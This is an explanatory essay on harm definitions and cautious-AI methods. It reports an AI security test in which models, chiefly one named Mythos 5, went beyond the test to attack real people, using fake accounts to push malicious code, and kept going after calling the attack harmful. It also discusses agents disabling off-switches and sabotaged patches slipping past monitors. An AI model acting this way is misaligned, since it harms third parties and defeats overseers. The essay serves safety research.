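# Can a machine avoid harm without knowing what harm is? Uncertainty about the goal and the acceptance of shutdown

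## What harm is, and what it means to know it

Designers want machines to avoid harming people, but nobody has a complete definition of harm to give them. Some researchers propose that a machine should instead stay uncertain about what people want, and treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that its plan is bad. The difficulty begins with the notion of harm itself.

Most attempts to define harm start from a comparison. An event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. It is "counterfactual" because one side of the comparison never happened. The account handles ordinary cases well. If a driver who isn't looking breaks a cyclist's leg, the driver has harmed the cyclist, because the cyclist would have been fine had the driver looked.

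The comparative account has trouble with other cases. Suppose Ann throws a brick through Ben's window while Cal stands behind her with a brick of his own, which he would have thrown a second later if she had not. Ben's window would have been broken anyway, so on the comparative account Ann did him no harm, which is hard to believe. This is a case of preemption, in which one cause acts before another that would have done the same damage. Now suppose Ann has $1,000 to spare and keeps it. Ben would have been better off if she had given it to him, so the account implies that she harmed him, though she only failed to benefit him.

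The designer of a machine can ignore these puzzles less easily than other people can, because a machine that followed the account strictly would be free to do any damage that somebody else was about to do, and every favour it withheld would count as a harm. The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded in *Doing Away with Harm* that moral philosophy should drop the notion of harm. In 2022 two groups of researchers tried instead to repair it with the mathematics of causation.

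### Two formal definitions

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. It adds a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for better, and a default utility, which is the level the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the outcome's utility is below the default, and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. What the paper calls strict harm also requires that the outcome be no better than what the alternative would actually have led to (condition H3).

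The definition depends heavily on what "caused" means. Halpern's test for causation allows some facts to stay as they actually were while the action changes. In Ben's case, if we hold fixed that Cal never threw and remove Ann's throw, the window survives, so Ann caused the damage. Suppose an intact window is worth 10 to Ben, which is also his default, and a broken one is worth 4. Ann strictly harmed him because the outcome is below his default, she caused it rather than a better one, and without her throw Cal would have left him at 4 anyway, which is no worse than what he got. If Cal had been planning to burn the house down, worth 0 to Ben, H3 would fail. Ann would still have harmed Ben, but not strictly, since her brick spared him something worse.

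The default utility explains why Ann does not harm Ben by keeping the $1,000 instead of giving it to him. His utility is 10 without the gift and would be 12 with it, but his default is 10, so he is not below it. If Ann owes Ben the money as wages, however, the natural default is 12, and keeping it harms him. The mathematics does not determine which default is right, because that depends on what people owe each other.

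Once an outcome is below the default, the repair affects only a narrow set of cases. Beckers and colleagues show that, for a given alternative, strict harm and the comparative account can disagree only when the actual and alternative outcomes have equal utility. The outcomes are equal in Ben's case because the window would have been broken either way.

Their definition gives a yes or no about a single case in which the facts are known. A machine that must choose in advance needs an amount, averaged over what it does not know. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, supply one. They fix a default action where Beckers and colleagues fix a default utility, and ask how much better things would have gone under it:

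harm = Σ P(y\* | what happened) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y is the outcome that occurred, y\* runs over the outcomes the default action might have produced, and U is the utility function. The "max" keeps only the cases where the default would have been better, so good luck for one patient cannot cancel bad luck for another.

Their example compares two drugs. Of 100 patients who get no treatment, 50 survive. Drug A cures 60 and does nothing for the other 40, half of whom survive anyway. Drug B cures 80 and kills the other 20 through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. With either drug, 80 patients survive, so a doctor who looks only at recovery rates has no reason to prefer one over the other.

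If the default action is no treatment, the two drugs differ in the harm they cause. Everyone who dies on A would have died untreated, so A's harm is zero. B kills 20 of every 100 patients, 10 of whom would have lived untreated, so its harm is 10 deaths per 100 patients. But B also saves 40 people who would otherwise have died, while A saves 30. As a result, 80 of every 100 patients survive on either drug (50 + 30 − 0 for A, 50 + 40 − 10 for B).

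Richens and colleagues propose that a machine subtract harm, multiplied by some weight, from the utility it is maximising. Any weight above zero breaks the tie in favour of A, but in other cases the choice between treatments depends on how large the weight is. An improved B that cured 85 patients and killed 15 would save five more people than A, but 7.5 of the deaths would be among patients who would have lived untreated. This version of B would score higher than A for any weight below two-thirds.

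They also prove that standard learning algorithms that cannot reason counterfactually are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after certain changes in their environment. Suppose the two drugs' mechanisms are swapped in a second population, so that A causes the allergy and B is the mild one. If hospitals record only who took what and who survived, the records are identical: 80 in 100 survive with A, 80 in 100 with B, and 50 in 100 with neither. A learner that scores actions by those records must treat both populations alike, so it will choose the drug that causes the fatal allergy in the second population if it favours A, and in the first if it favours B.

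This is a problem for the remedy as well. Even a perfect randomised trial yields only those survival rates, which are compatible with any harm between 0 and 20 deaths per 100 for either drug. To arrive at 10, the machine needs to know something about how B kills. The definition specifies what to compute, but the machine has to find the causal model itself.

### The baseline decides the verdict

Both definitions depend on a baseline, the alternative to which the outcome is compared. "No treatment" was a natural choice for the drugs, but a hospital that already treats everybody might compare a new drug with the one it uses now. The table gives the harm of each drug, in deaths per 100 patients, for three baselines, assuming that an allergic reaction to B is equally likely however the patient would have fared without B.

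| Baseline | Harm of drug A | Harm of drug B |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Drug A | 0 | 16 |
| Drug B | 16 | 0 |

The 16 comes from the 20 patients who die on one drug, four-fifths of whom would have lived on the other. In a hospital where B is the standard, it is the doctor who switches to A who does the harm. The drugs are the same in every row, and nothing in the formula picks the row. (Methods that penalise a machine for side effects, meaning changes that its task did not call for, run into the same choice.)

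Mathematical models of shutdown mostly measure harm against a stipulated baseline, the machine being off. The off-switch game is a one-round model in which a machine can act, switch itself off or let a human decide. Being off has utility zero, and an action is harmful if and only if the human's utility for it is below zero.

This notion of harm is much simpler than either definition above. It doesn't test for causation, and it combines everyone's outcomes into one total. Suppose a machine gives drug B to patients who would otherwise have had nothing, and each survivor counts as one. The average is 0.8 per patient with the machine on and 0.5 with it off, so the action counts as harmless by a wide margin, even though ten people died who would have lived without the drug. But the notion doesn't count a small gift as harm, since a machine that does less good than it could is still above zero.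 It also matches the choice facing a human with a hand on the switch, who has to decide whether it is better to let the machine continue or to stop it.

However, the human's welfare when the machine is off depends on what the rest of the world does after it stops. If a nurse steps in with drug A, being off is worth 0.8 and using B gains nothing. If the machine stops halfway through an operation, being off may be the worst of the outcomes considered, and then nearly anything the machine does counts as harmless. For this reason, some models add a caution condition, which requires that switching the machine off leave the human no worse off than a fixed neutral level.

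### Four ways of knowing harm

A machine that lacks knowledge of harm could be missing several different things.

A machine that does not know what harm is may lack a definition of it. A definition would help less than one might expect, because the formal definitions take a utility function and a causal model as inputs. A machine that had the formula but did not know what Ben values could not work out whether Ann had harmed him.

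A machine might instead have a utility function that already encodes harm by subtracting the right amount for every injury. It would then need no concept of harm, just as a chess program needs no concept of regret to protect its queen. But the function would have to encode harm correctly. One that counts survivors may seem humane, yet it assigns A and B the same value.

Recognising cases of harm is another kind of knowledge. Most people could not define harm to a philosopher's satisfaction, but they can tell that Ann harmed Ben and that the driver harmed the cyclist. Large language models have much of this ability because they are trained on huge amounts of human writing. Since the ability doesn't come with a rule, it doesn't guarantee a correct judgement in the next case.

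Finally, a machine may know whom to ask. The machine in the off-switch game has only this kind of knowledge. It assigns probabilities to how much the human might value its action, and it assumes that the human knows better. Proposals that rely on goal uncertainty, the machine's uncertainty about the human's utility function, therefore need no definition of harm. They do need the human to be a good source of information, which is not always the case. For example, a patient can tell the machine that they would rather live, but cannot tell it which of the two drugs will kill them.

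### Whether a complete specification is impossible

The case for asking would be much stronger if nobody could ever write a complete definition of harm. The first version of a paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Robin Young, from January 2025, offered a proof that nobody could. The revised version, *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025), omits the proof and addresses a different question. That is a reason not to rely on the proof, and the argument also has a problem.

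It uses two quantities from information theory. Let O be the truth about whether a case is harmful and S the verdict of a written specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain O is, and the mutual information I(O;S) measures how much learning S reduces that uncertainty. The original argument was that wherever the standard of harm lies outside the specification, I(O;S) must be less than H(O), so the specification always misses some harm.

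But the shortfall is, by definition, H(O|S), the uncertainty about harm that remains once the specification's verdict is known. It is zero exactly when the verdict determines whether harm is present in every case. Claiming that it is always above zero therefore assumes what was to be proved, that no specification settles every case. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, two of them harmful, so that H(O) is one bit. A specification that flags only one of the harmful situations provides about 0.31 bits of information about harm. A specification that flags both, with no false alarms, provides the full bit, and this is mathematically possible. It remains possible when the standard comes from outside. The rules of chess define checkmate independently of any program, yet a short program can identify every checkmate.

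Showing that a complete specification of harm is impossible would take a further premise about harm itself, for instance that it depends on facts about people that are too many and too changeable for any finite rule. That premise may well be true. But Ben's default, which changed when the money turned out to be wages, and the drug table, which had no privileged row, support only the weaker claim that nobody has a complete specification or is close to one. That is enough for goal uncertainty, because a machine can be uncertain about its goal whether or not somebody could in principle remove the uncertainty.

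### Recognising harm and doing it anyway

The revised paper also concerns what a machine does with the knowledge it has. Young imagines two machines that each look after a garden for an owner who likes native plants in a natural arrangement. The first has learned a wrong idea of beauty and plants imported tulips in hexagons. The second understands the owner's taste exactly but aims to save effort, so it lays out native flowers when the owner visits and goes back to plain grass afterwards. An owner who visits only now and then may not be able to tell which fault a machine has. Better information about the owner's taste could correct only the first.

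In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well models could break into a simulated network. The models had internet access, and their developers' cyber safeguards were off. Some of the models unexpectedly targeted real people and organisations outside the test, which AISI disclosed the next month in its *Incident Report*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm.

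Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic rated the case about as serious as an earlier incident with the same model, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

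During the run, the model had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, so perhaps it had the facts wrong, like the gardener with the tulips. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was the real one. From each edited summary, they separately let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator standing in for the internet, and asked it directly about the attack.

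When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the attack after giving it about four clarifications, it called the attack harmful and out of scope more often than not. Yet even with all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 samples, either by carrying out a further attack or by preparing one. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap showed clearly in three models, all from Anthropic (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

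It is unclear from the models' written reasoning whether they knew they were doing harm and did not care. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people, often alongside a statement that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for that conclusion. The most common was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant was a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. All the bad arguments supported carrying on with the task, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", but they grant that their evidence for its cause is indirect, since they had no access to training details and relied heavily on what the models wrote about themselves.

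On either reading, the machine could recognise harm, but this ability did not govern its actions. It showed the ability when asked about harm, but mostly not while working through a long task towards a goal.

It is less clear how far this extends to other models. In a second experiment, AISI put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. Anthropic's later models tried to deliver the code in 1% of their runs or less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI cannot rule out that those models behaved well because they recognised that their behaviour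 was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

The researchers then kept the 16 clarifications about who would get hurt and added a section to the summary explicitly telling Mythos 5 not to attack. The attack continued in 3 of 25 samples, down from 25 of 25, so the prohibition had a far larger effect than the clarifications. Three is still bad, even considering that such an order would normally come from the user or the operator rather than the model's own notes.

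## Acting cautiously without a definition of harm

A prohibition like the one given to Mythos 5 covers only what its author thought to forbid, so a machine without a definition of harm needs a way to handle the rest. Researchers have developed three strategies: limit how much the machine changes, plan for the worst goal that people might plausibly have, and ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Each replaces the question "is this harmful?" with one that is easier to compute. Someone still has to supply knowledge about harm, and the strategies differ mainly in the stage at which they require it.

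### Limiting what the machine changes

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, built prohibitions into planning software. In one of their examples, a program told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. To prevent this, they let people write two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule forbids the program from making a condition false wherever it was true at the start, and it overrides the user's orders. A "restore" rule only requires the program to tidy up afterwards, for instance by recompressing files it had to open, and the user's orders override it.

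Suppose the rule is that every file must either exist or be on tape, and the program could delete paper.tex to free up space. Before adding the deletion to its plan, it checks each effect of the action against each rule and finds that deleting the file breaks this rule unless the file is on tape. It can copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free up space. If every way of getting disk use below 90% destroys a file that has no backup, it refuses the order.

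The check is quick, and the program needs no theory of harm of its own because the user has supplied one as a list. The rule about backups does not stop the program from emailing the paper to a rival. Weld and Etzioni also assume that the program knows the complete state of the world, that nothing else changes it, and that every action has predictable effects. They offered the scheme to illustrate the problem and left open how to relax those assumptions.

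Later researchers tried to replace the list with a general measure of change. *Be Considerate* (2021) gives the usual form, which is the task reward minus a weighted distance between the state the machine brings about and some baseline state. The distance measure is hard to choose. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises the machine for making states harder to reach. The penalty for moving a chair is small because the machine can move it back, while the penalty for breaking a vase is larger because the machine can no longer reach any state with an intact vase.

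Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this from states to goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which need not include the right one. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the machine could pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) describes the penalty as an average:

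penalty(a) = (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Here n is the number of auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ(a) is the most the machine can expect to achieve on goal i if it takes action a now and pursues only goal i from then on. The machine scores each action by its task reward minus λ times the penalty, where λ is a weight that the designer sets. (The 2019 version also rescales the penalty, so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter.)

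Suppose a robot has to fetch a key from the other side of a room. Fetching the key is worth 5 if the robot goes straight across, which breaks a vase, and 4 if it takes the longer way round. The table shows how much it could then achieve on four auxiliary goals.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Straight across | Round the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the table | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Vase full of water | 6 | 0 | 6 |
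| Robot at the door | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Robot at its charger | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Average change | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |

With λ at 1, going straight across scores 5 − 4 = 1, going round scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, and doing nothing scores 0. The robot goes round, although nobody has told it that the vase is worth anything. But the weight has to be roughly right. The robot breaks the vase if λ is below about 0.29 and never fetches the key if it is above 8.

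Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough. This is a decent reply to the objection that the designer has built in the answer by mentioning the vase in two of the four goals. Breaking things interferes with so many goals that it probably interferes with the right one. But the researchers showed this in tiny grid worlds, where a random goal assigns a number to every possible state. It is much less clear what a random goal would look like in a hospital, or whether it would have anything to do with patients.

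#### The choice of baseline

Each of their five grid worlds contains one trap. In the first three, the robot can push a crate into a corner where it gets stuck, bump into a person, or disable its off-switch, respectively. In the fourth, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the trap is to put the vase back on the belt afterwards. In the fifth, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the trap is to block it. The table compares a robot that has no penalty with robots that have several different penalties, all of which plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world.

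| Penalty | Compared with | Changes that count | Traps the robot fell into |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability | never having acted | losses | off-switch, vase |
| Attainable utility | the starting state | gains and losses | off-switch, pallet |
| Attainable utility | never having acted | gains and losses | vase |
| Attainable utility | doing nothing at this step | losses | off-switch |
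| Attainable utility | doing nothing at this step | gains and losses | none |

A robot that compares the world with its starting state treats every change as its own doing, even the movement of a clock's hands, so it blocks the pallet. If it instead compares the world with one in which it never acted, the vase would have broken in that world, so the robot rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that same step avoids both mistakes.

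Even then, the comparison has to cover enough future steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step, with each later step counting for 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the off-switch now is worth 250 in total. Doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step is worth 249. A robot that looks only one step ahead therefore calculates a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, although the difference between escaping shutdown and being off is 250. The version of attainable utility preservation that learned without a model of its world disabled the switch for this reason.

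#### What a limit on effects gets wrong

The penalty measures changes in the machine's abilities, and people can suffer without those abilities changing. If the robot reads its owner's diary aloud to the neighbours, the penalty is zero, because the robot can still put the vase on the table, fill it, and reach the door and the charger. An act that injures somebody is penalised only if one of the auxiliary goals depends on that person's wellbeing.

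Useful acts can incur large penalties. Suppose the room is on fire, and the comparison extends far enough into the future for it to burn down. If the robot does nothing, it will be unable to achieve any of the four goals. If it puts the fire out, it can achieve as much as before. Compared with doing nothing, that is an average change of 7.5, nearly twice the penalty for breaking the vase. If putting out the fire is worth 5 and λ is 1, the robot's score for doing so is −2.5, so it lets the room burn.

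Counting only losses would remove the penalty for putting out a fire, since doing so only increases what the robot can achieve. But it would also remove the penalty for disabling the off-switch. A robot that is off can achieve none of its goals, and one that has disabled the switch can achieve all of them, so the average change is again 7.5, all of it gain. To treat the two cases differently, the robot would have to know that a fire is bad and a shutdown may not be.

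Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, so the method never penalizes harm by inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered extending their rules to make a program step in when people endanger themselves. They expected users to find this extremely annoying and worried that the program would neglect useful work to look for dangers it might prevent.

The designer therefore still relies on knowledge of harm when choosing the auxiliary goals, the baseline and λ. The baseline is as hard to choose here as it was for the two drugs. Turner and colleagues suggest that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be, which is hard to quantify.

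#### A weight that adjusts itself

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let experience set the weight. They keep the shape of the penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with a panel of overseers, which can be small AI models or anything else that produces a score. The penalty for an action adds up how far each overseer's score for it differs from that overseer's score for a fallback action, such as doing nothing. The machine picks the action with the highest utility minus λ times the penalty. (Utility here means the machine's own score, which may reflect bad aims.) It then finds out whether a violation occurred and updates the weight:

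new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate that the user will tolerate, and η is a step size. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a clean step lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen clean steps therefore offset one violation, so λ stays level only if one step in 20 is a violation. If violations are more frequent, λ rises until the machine always chooses the fallback.

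This guarantees that the violation rate is at most α plus a term inversely proportional to the number of steps, even if an adversary chooses the situations. For example, if α is 5%, λ starts at 0, and the machine always takes the fallback once λ reaches 3, the violation rate after 300 steps is at most 5% + 11/300, or about 8.7%.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote three patches for each issue, each with a different amount of effort. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly instructed it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it beside four random files from the project. The fallback was the patch written with the least effort.

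| Rule for choosing a patch | Sabotaged patches accepted | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the trade-off isn't obviously worthwhile. At the 5% target, it solved about seven more issues than the fallback did but let through 15 sabotaged patches. It did better in a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a set of games with labels for ethical violations, where a 15% target reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

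The guarantee assumes that someone labels the violations. In the software test this was easy, because the researchers had planted the vulnerabilities. In the games, another AI model counted the violations, following the benchmark's labelling scheme, and the fallback was the action with the fewest violations. If the labeller misses half of all violations at random, the controller will hold the recorded rate at 5% while the true rate is about 10%. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds despite delays and random errors that average out, but if a labeller consistently misses one kind of violation, its errors don't average out. They also acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since it becomes stricter only after something has gone wrong.

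### Planning for the worst plausible goal

Another response is for the machine to treat its written goal as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than taking it literally. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that machines interpret their reward functions this way in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017).

The rewards a designer writes are good evidence of the designer's goal only in situations the designer had in mind. If the designer pictured only grass and dirt when writing a robot's rewards, the absence of a penalty for lava does not show that lava is harmless. The robot should consider many possible goals that match on grass and dirt but differ on lava. It can then avoid lava by choosing the plan whose worst result across those goals is the least bad.

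For example, suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel either across a flower bed or along a gravel path. It estimates a 90% chance that only the delivery matters, a 9% chance that the flowers matter a great deal, and a 1% chance that a baby is asleep beside the path and its parents care very much about keeping it asleep.

| Choice | Only delivery matters | Flowers matter | Baby asleep | Worst case |
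|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bed | 6 | −94 | 6 | −94 |
| Gravel path | 3 | 3 | −17 | −17 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot considers only the first two possibilities, the worst case on the gravel is 3, so it takes the gravel and spares the flowers. It only needs to be told that flowers might be valuable. If it also considers the baby, every route is bad under some goal, so it stays put. The baby's low probability makes no difference, because the worst case doesn't depend on probabilities. A robot that maximised the average would still take the gravel, which is worth 2.8 on average, compared with −3 for the flower bed and 0 for staying put.

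The more goals the robot considers, the more likely it is that each action is terrible under at least one of them. A pessimistic robot then ends up doing nothing, provided that doing nothing is safe under all of them. Knowing that doing nothing is safe already requires knowing something about harm. If the parcel might contain urgent medicine, and staying put could therefore be worth −50, the robot would choose the gravel path again, because its worst case is only −17.

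Leaving out a possible goal is dangerous because pessimism protects only against possibilities on the list. Suppose there really is a baby, but the robot considers only the first two columns. It calculates that the result of taking the gravel path can be no worse than 3, so it takes that path, wakes the baby and gets −17. Adding the baby to the list would prevent this, but it would also paralyse the robot.

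#### Ruling possibilities out

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a partial solution in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The machine looks for the most alarming hypothesis that is still plausible given the evidence, and rejects an action if harm is too likely under that hypothesis.

The argument compares a hypothesis's prior, which is its probability before the machine takes the evidence into account, with its posterior, which is its probability afterwards. Evidence seldom pushes the posterior of a true hypothesis far below its prior. If the true hypothesis has a nonzero prior, the chance that its posterior ever falls below a fraction δ of that prior is at most δ. Suppose the prior is 1% and the machine accepts a 5% risk of error. The machine then has to keep every hypothesis whose posterior is at least 0.05%. With 95% confidence, the true hypothesis is always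 among those it keeps, so the true probability of harm is never higher than the highest probability of harm under any of them.

Under this rule, the robot can't ignore a 1% chance of a baby, so it stays put for now. But this kind of caution can fade as the machine learns. If the robot finds evidence that is a little more than 20 times as likely without a baby as with one, such as an empty nursery, the probability of a baby drops below 0.05% and the robot can take the gravel path.

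The rule has two requirements that are hard to meet. The true hypothesis must have a nonzero prior probability, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Each hypothesis must also give a probability of harm, so somebody must already have specified what counts as harm. The bound handles uncertainty about whether an action will violate a safety specification, but it takes the specification as given.

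#### Treating novelty as danger

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, avoid specifying harm by being pessimistic about anything unprecedented. Their machine receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. Once it has got used to high rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. If it thinks there is a probability p that rewards will be −L from now on, the value it expects is at most

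1 − (L + 1) × p

When the expected value falls to −1, the machine hands control to a mentor, a human or a trusted program that knows a safe way to continue. It has to hand over by the time its suspicion, p, reaches 2% if L is 99, or 0.1% if L is 1,999. If there were no mentor and the only alternative were to do nothing for a reward of 0, a machine with L at 1,999 would reject any action with more than a 0.05% chance of permanent disaster, which could rule out nearly every action in an open world.

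The suspicion comes from the prior, which includes every environment that a computer program could describe. For any event that has never happened, some of those environments behave normally until it happens and then give a reward of −L forever. The shorter the event's description, the more weight these environments get. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the machine will never trigger an event with a short description unless a mentor has triggered it first. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the description, so an event that takes 20 bits to describe needs an L of about a million times some constant.

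In the long run, the machine still does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and it hands over for safety only a limited number of times. The limit grows with ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. For a machine with L = 99, w = 1/1,000 and a planning horizon of about 100 steps, the limit is about 68,000 steps on average. If w is zero, the limit is infinite and good performance is no longer guaranteed.

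The approach develops a 2020 paper by Cohen and Marcus Hutter, *Pessimism about unknown unknowns inspires conservatism*. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, the earlier agent assumed the worst among its models of the world, was more complicated, and had a weaker safety bound, with no estimate of how quickly it would match its mentor. Neither agent is close to practical use, because the ideal version of the new one can't run on any computer and a computable version of the old one would be very slow.

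The machine also misses opportunities, because novelty is a poor stand-in for harm. It avoids cures that no mentor could have found along with disasters that no mentor would have caused, since both are unprecedented. The guarantee covers only what the mentors have never done, so it doesn't rule out familiar harms. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the machine might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

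### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Ebtekar and Cohen's machine has an elaborate prior and uses the mentor as an additional safeguard. The machine in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) has no such prior and learns everything from the mentor.

In their model, the machine meets a new situation in each of T rounds. It either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which in the paper means any irreparable harm. The machine's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all the rounds is the product of these probabilities, so even a 0.1% risk per round leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds.

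The machine observes only the mentor's answers, never the probabilities. Plaut and colleagues want the machine's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor to approach zero as T grows, since the machine would otherwise be dangerous. They also want the share of rounds in which it asks to approach zero, because a machine that keeps asking often might as well let the mentor do the job.

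#### What the machine has to assume

To act without asking, the machine has to reuse old answers in new situations. The model therefore assumes what the paper calls local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. L now limits how quickly the risk of reusing old advice can grow as situations become less alike. It is unrelated to the L of the golden handcuffs. Suppose a doctor has advised on a 3 mm spot in an X-ray, the next patient's spot measures 3.1 mm, and L is 0.1 per millimetre. Reusing the advice then changes the risk by at most one percentage point.

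This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that without a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be, any machine that asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

An example with a million rounds shows why. The possible situations are divided into 10,000 sections, and the correct action in one reveals nothing about the correct action in the others. A machine that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It has to guess in those, so it acts wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. With L at 1, the assumption limits the average risk of catastrophe from a wrong action to one in 40,000. But over 450,000 wrong actions, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about one in 77,000.

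The machine therefore also needs to know a family of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the family contains every possible combination of answers. The family of rules "operate if the spot is larger than some size" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule operates on the smaller of two spots and spares the larger. If the VC dimension is finite and the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places, the machine can succeed. (A stricter measure of simplicity, the Littlestone dimension, works even when an adversary picks the situations.)

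#### How many questions it takes

The algorithm keeps an estimate of the mentor's policy, which it improves by occasionally asking the mentor at random. In each round it works out what action the estimated policy would take, then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the algorithm takes the action, and otherwise it asks the mentor what to do.

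Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) improved the trade-off between questions and risk in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In their version, with a million rounds, situations that differ in only one respect, and L at 1, the machine asks about 32,000 questions and makes about 32 mistakes, if constants and logarithms are left out. It acts on its own only when the nearest relevant answer is within 0.001, so each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, and the total extra risk is about 3%.

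The bounds are much worse when situations differ in many respects, because the machine needs far more examples before every new situation is close to an old one. The table makes the same simplifications and assumes a million rounds. It shows how the bounds scale, but it is not a forecast.

| Respects in which situations differ | Extra risk, 2024 | Questions, 2024 | Extra risk, 2025 | Questions, 2025 |
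|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 | 3% | 32,000 |
| 10 | 52% | 720,000 | 53% | 530,000 |

With ten dimensions, the machine asks in more than half the rounds, and the bound still allows a 50% chance of catastrophe. Both figures eventually shrink relative to T, but describing a real patient or street would take far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that with many dimensions, their bounds are barely better than asking every time. They suggest that giving the machine a stock of examples beforehand could help a lot.

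The 2025 paper also covers machines that must do a job as well as avoid catastrophe. Earlier guarantees often measured only how well a machine did from the state it had reached, so a machine that had done irreparable damage could still count as a success. Plaut and colleagues compare the machine's whole history with the history the mentor would have had from the same start. They prove that the machine's average reward per round approaches the mentor's, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help goes to zero, even when some mistakes are permanent.

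#### Where the knowledge sits

The machine never observes the probability of catastrophe, so its behaviour can't depend on how anyone defines catastrophe. The guarantee in these results holds for every definition at once, as long as similar situations call for similar actions under that definition, so nobody has to specify harm or label violations.

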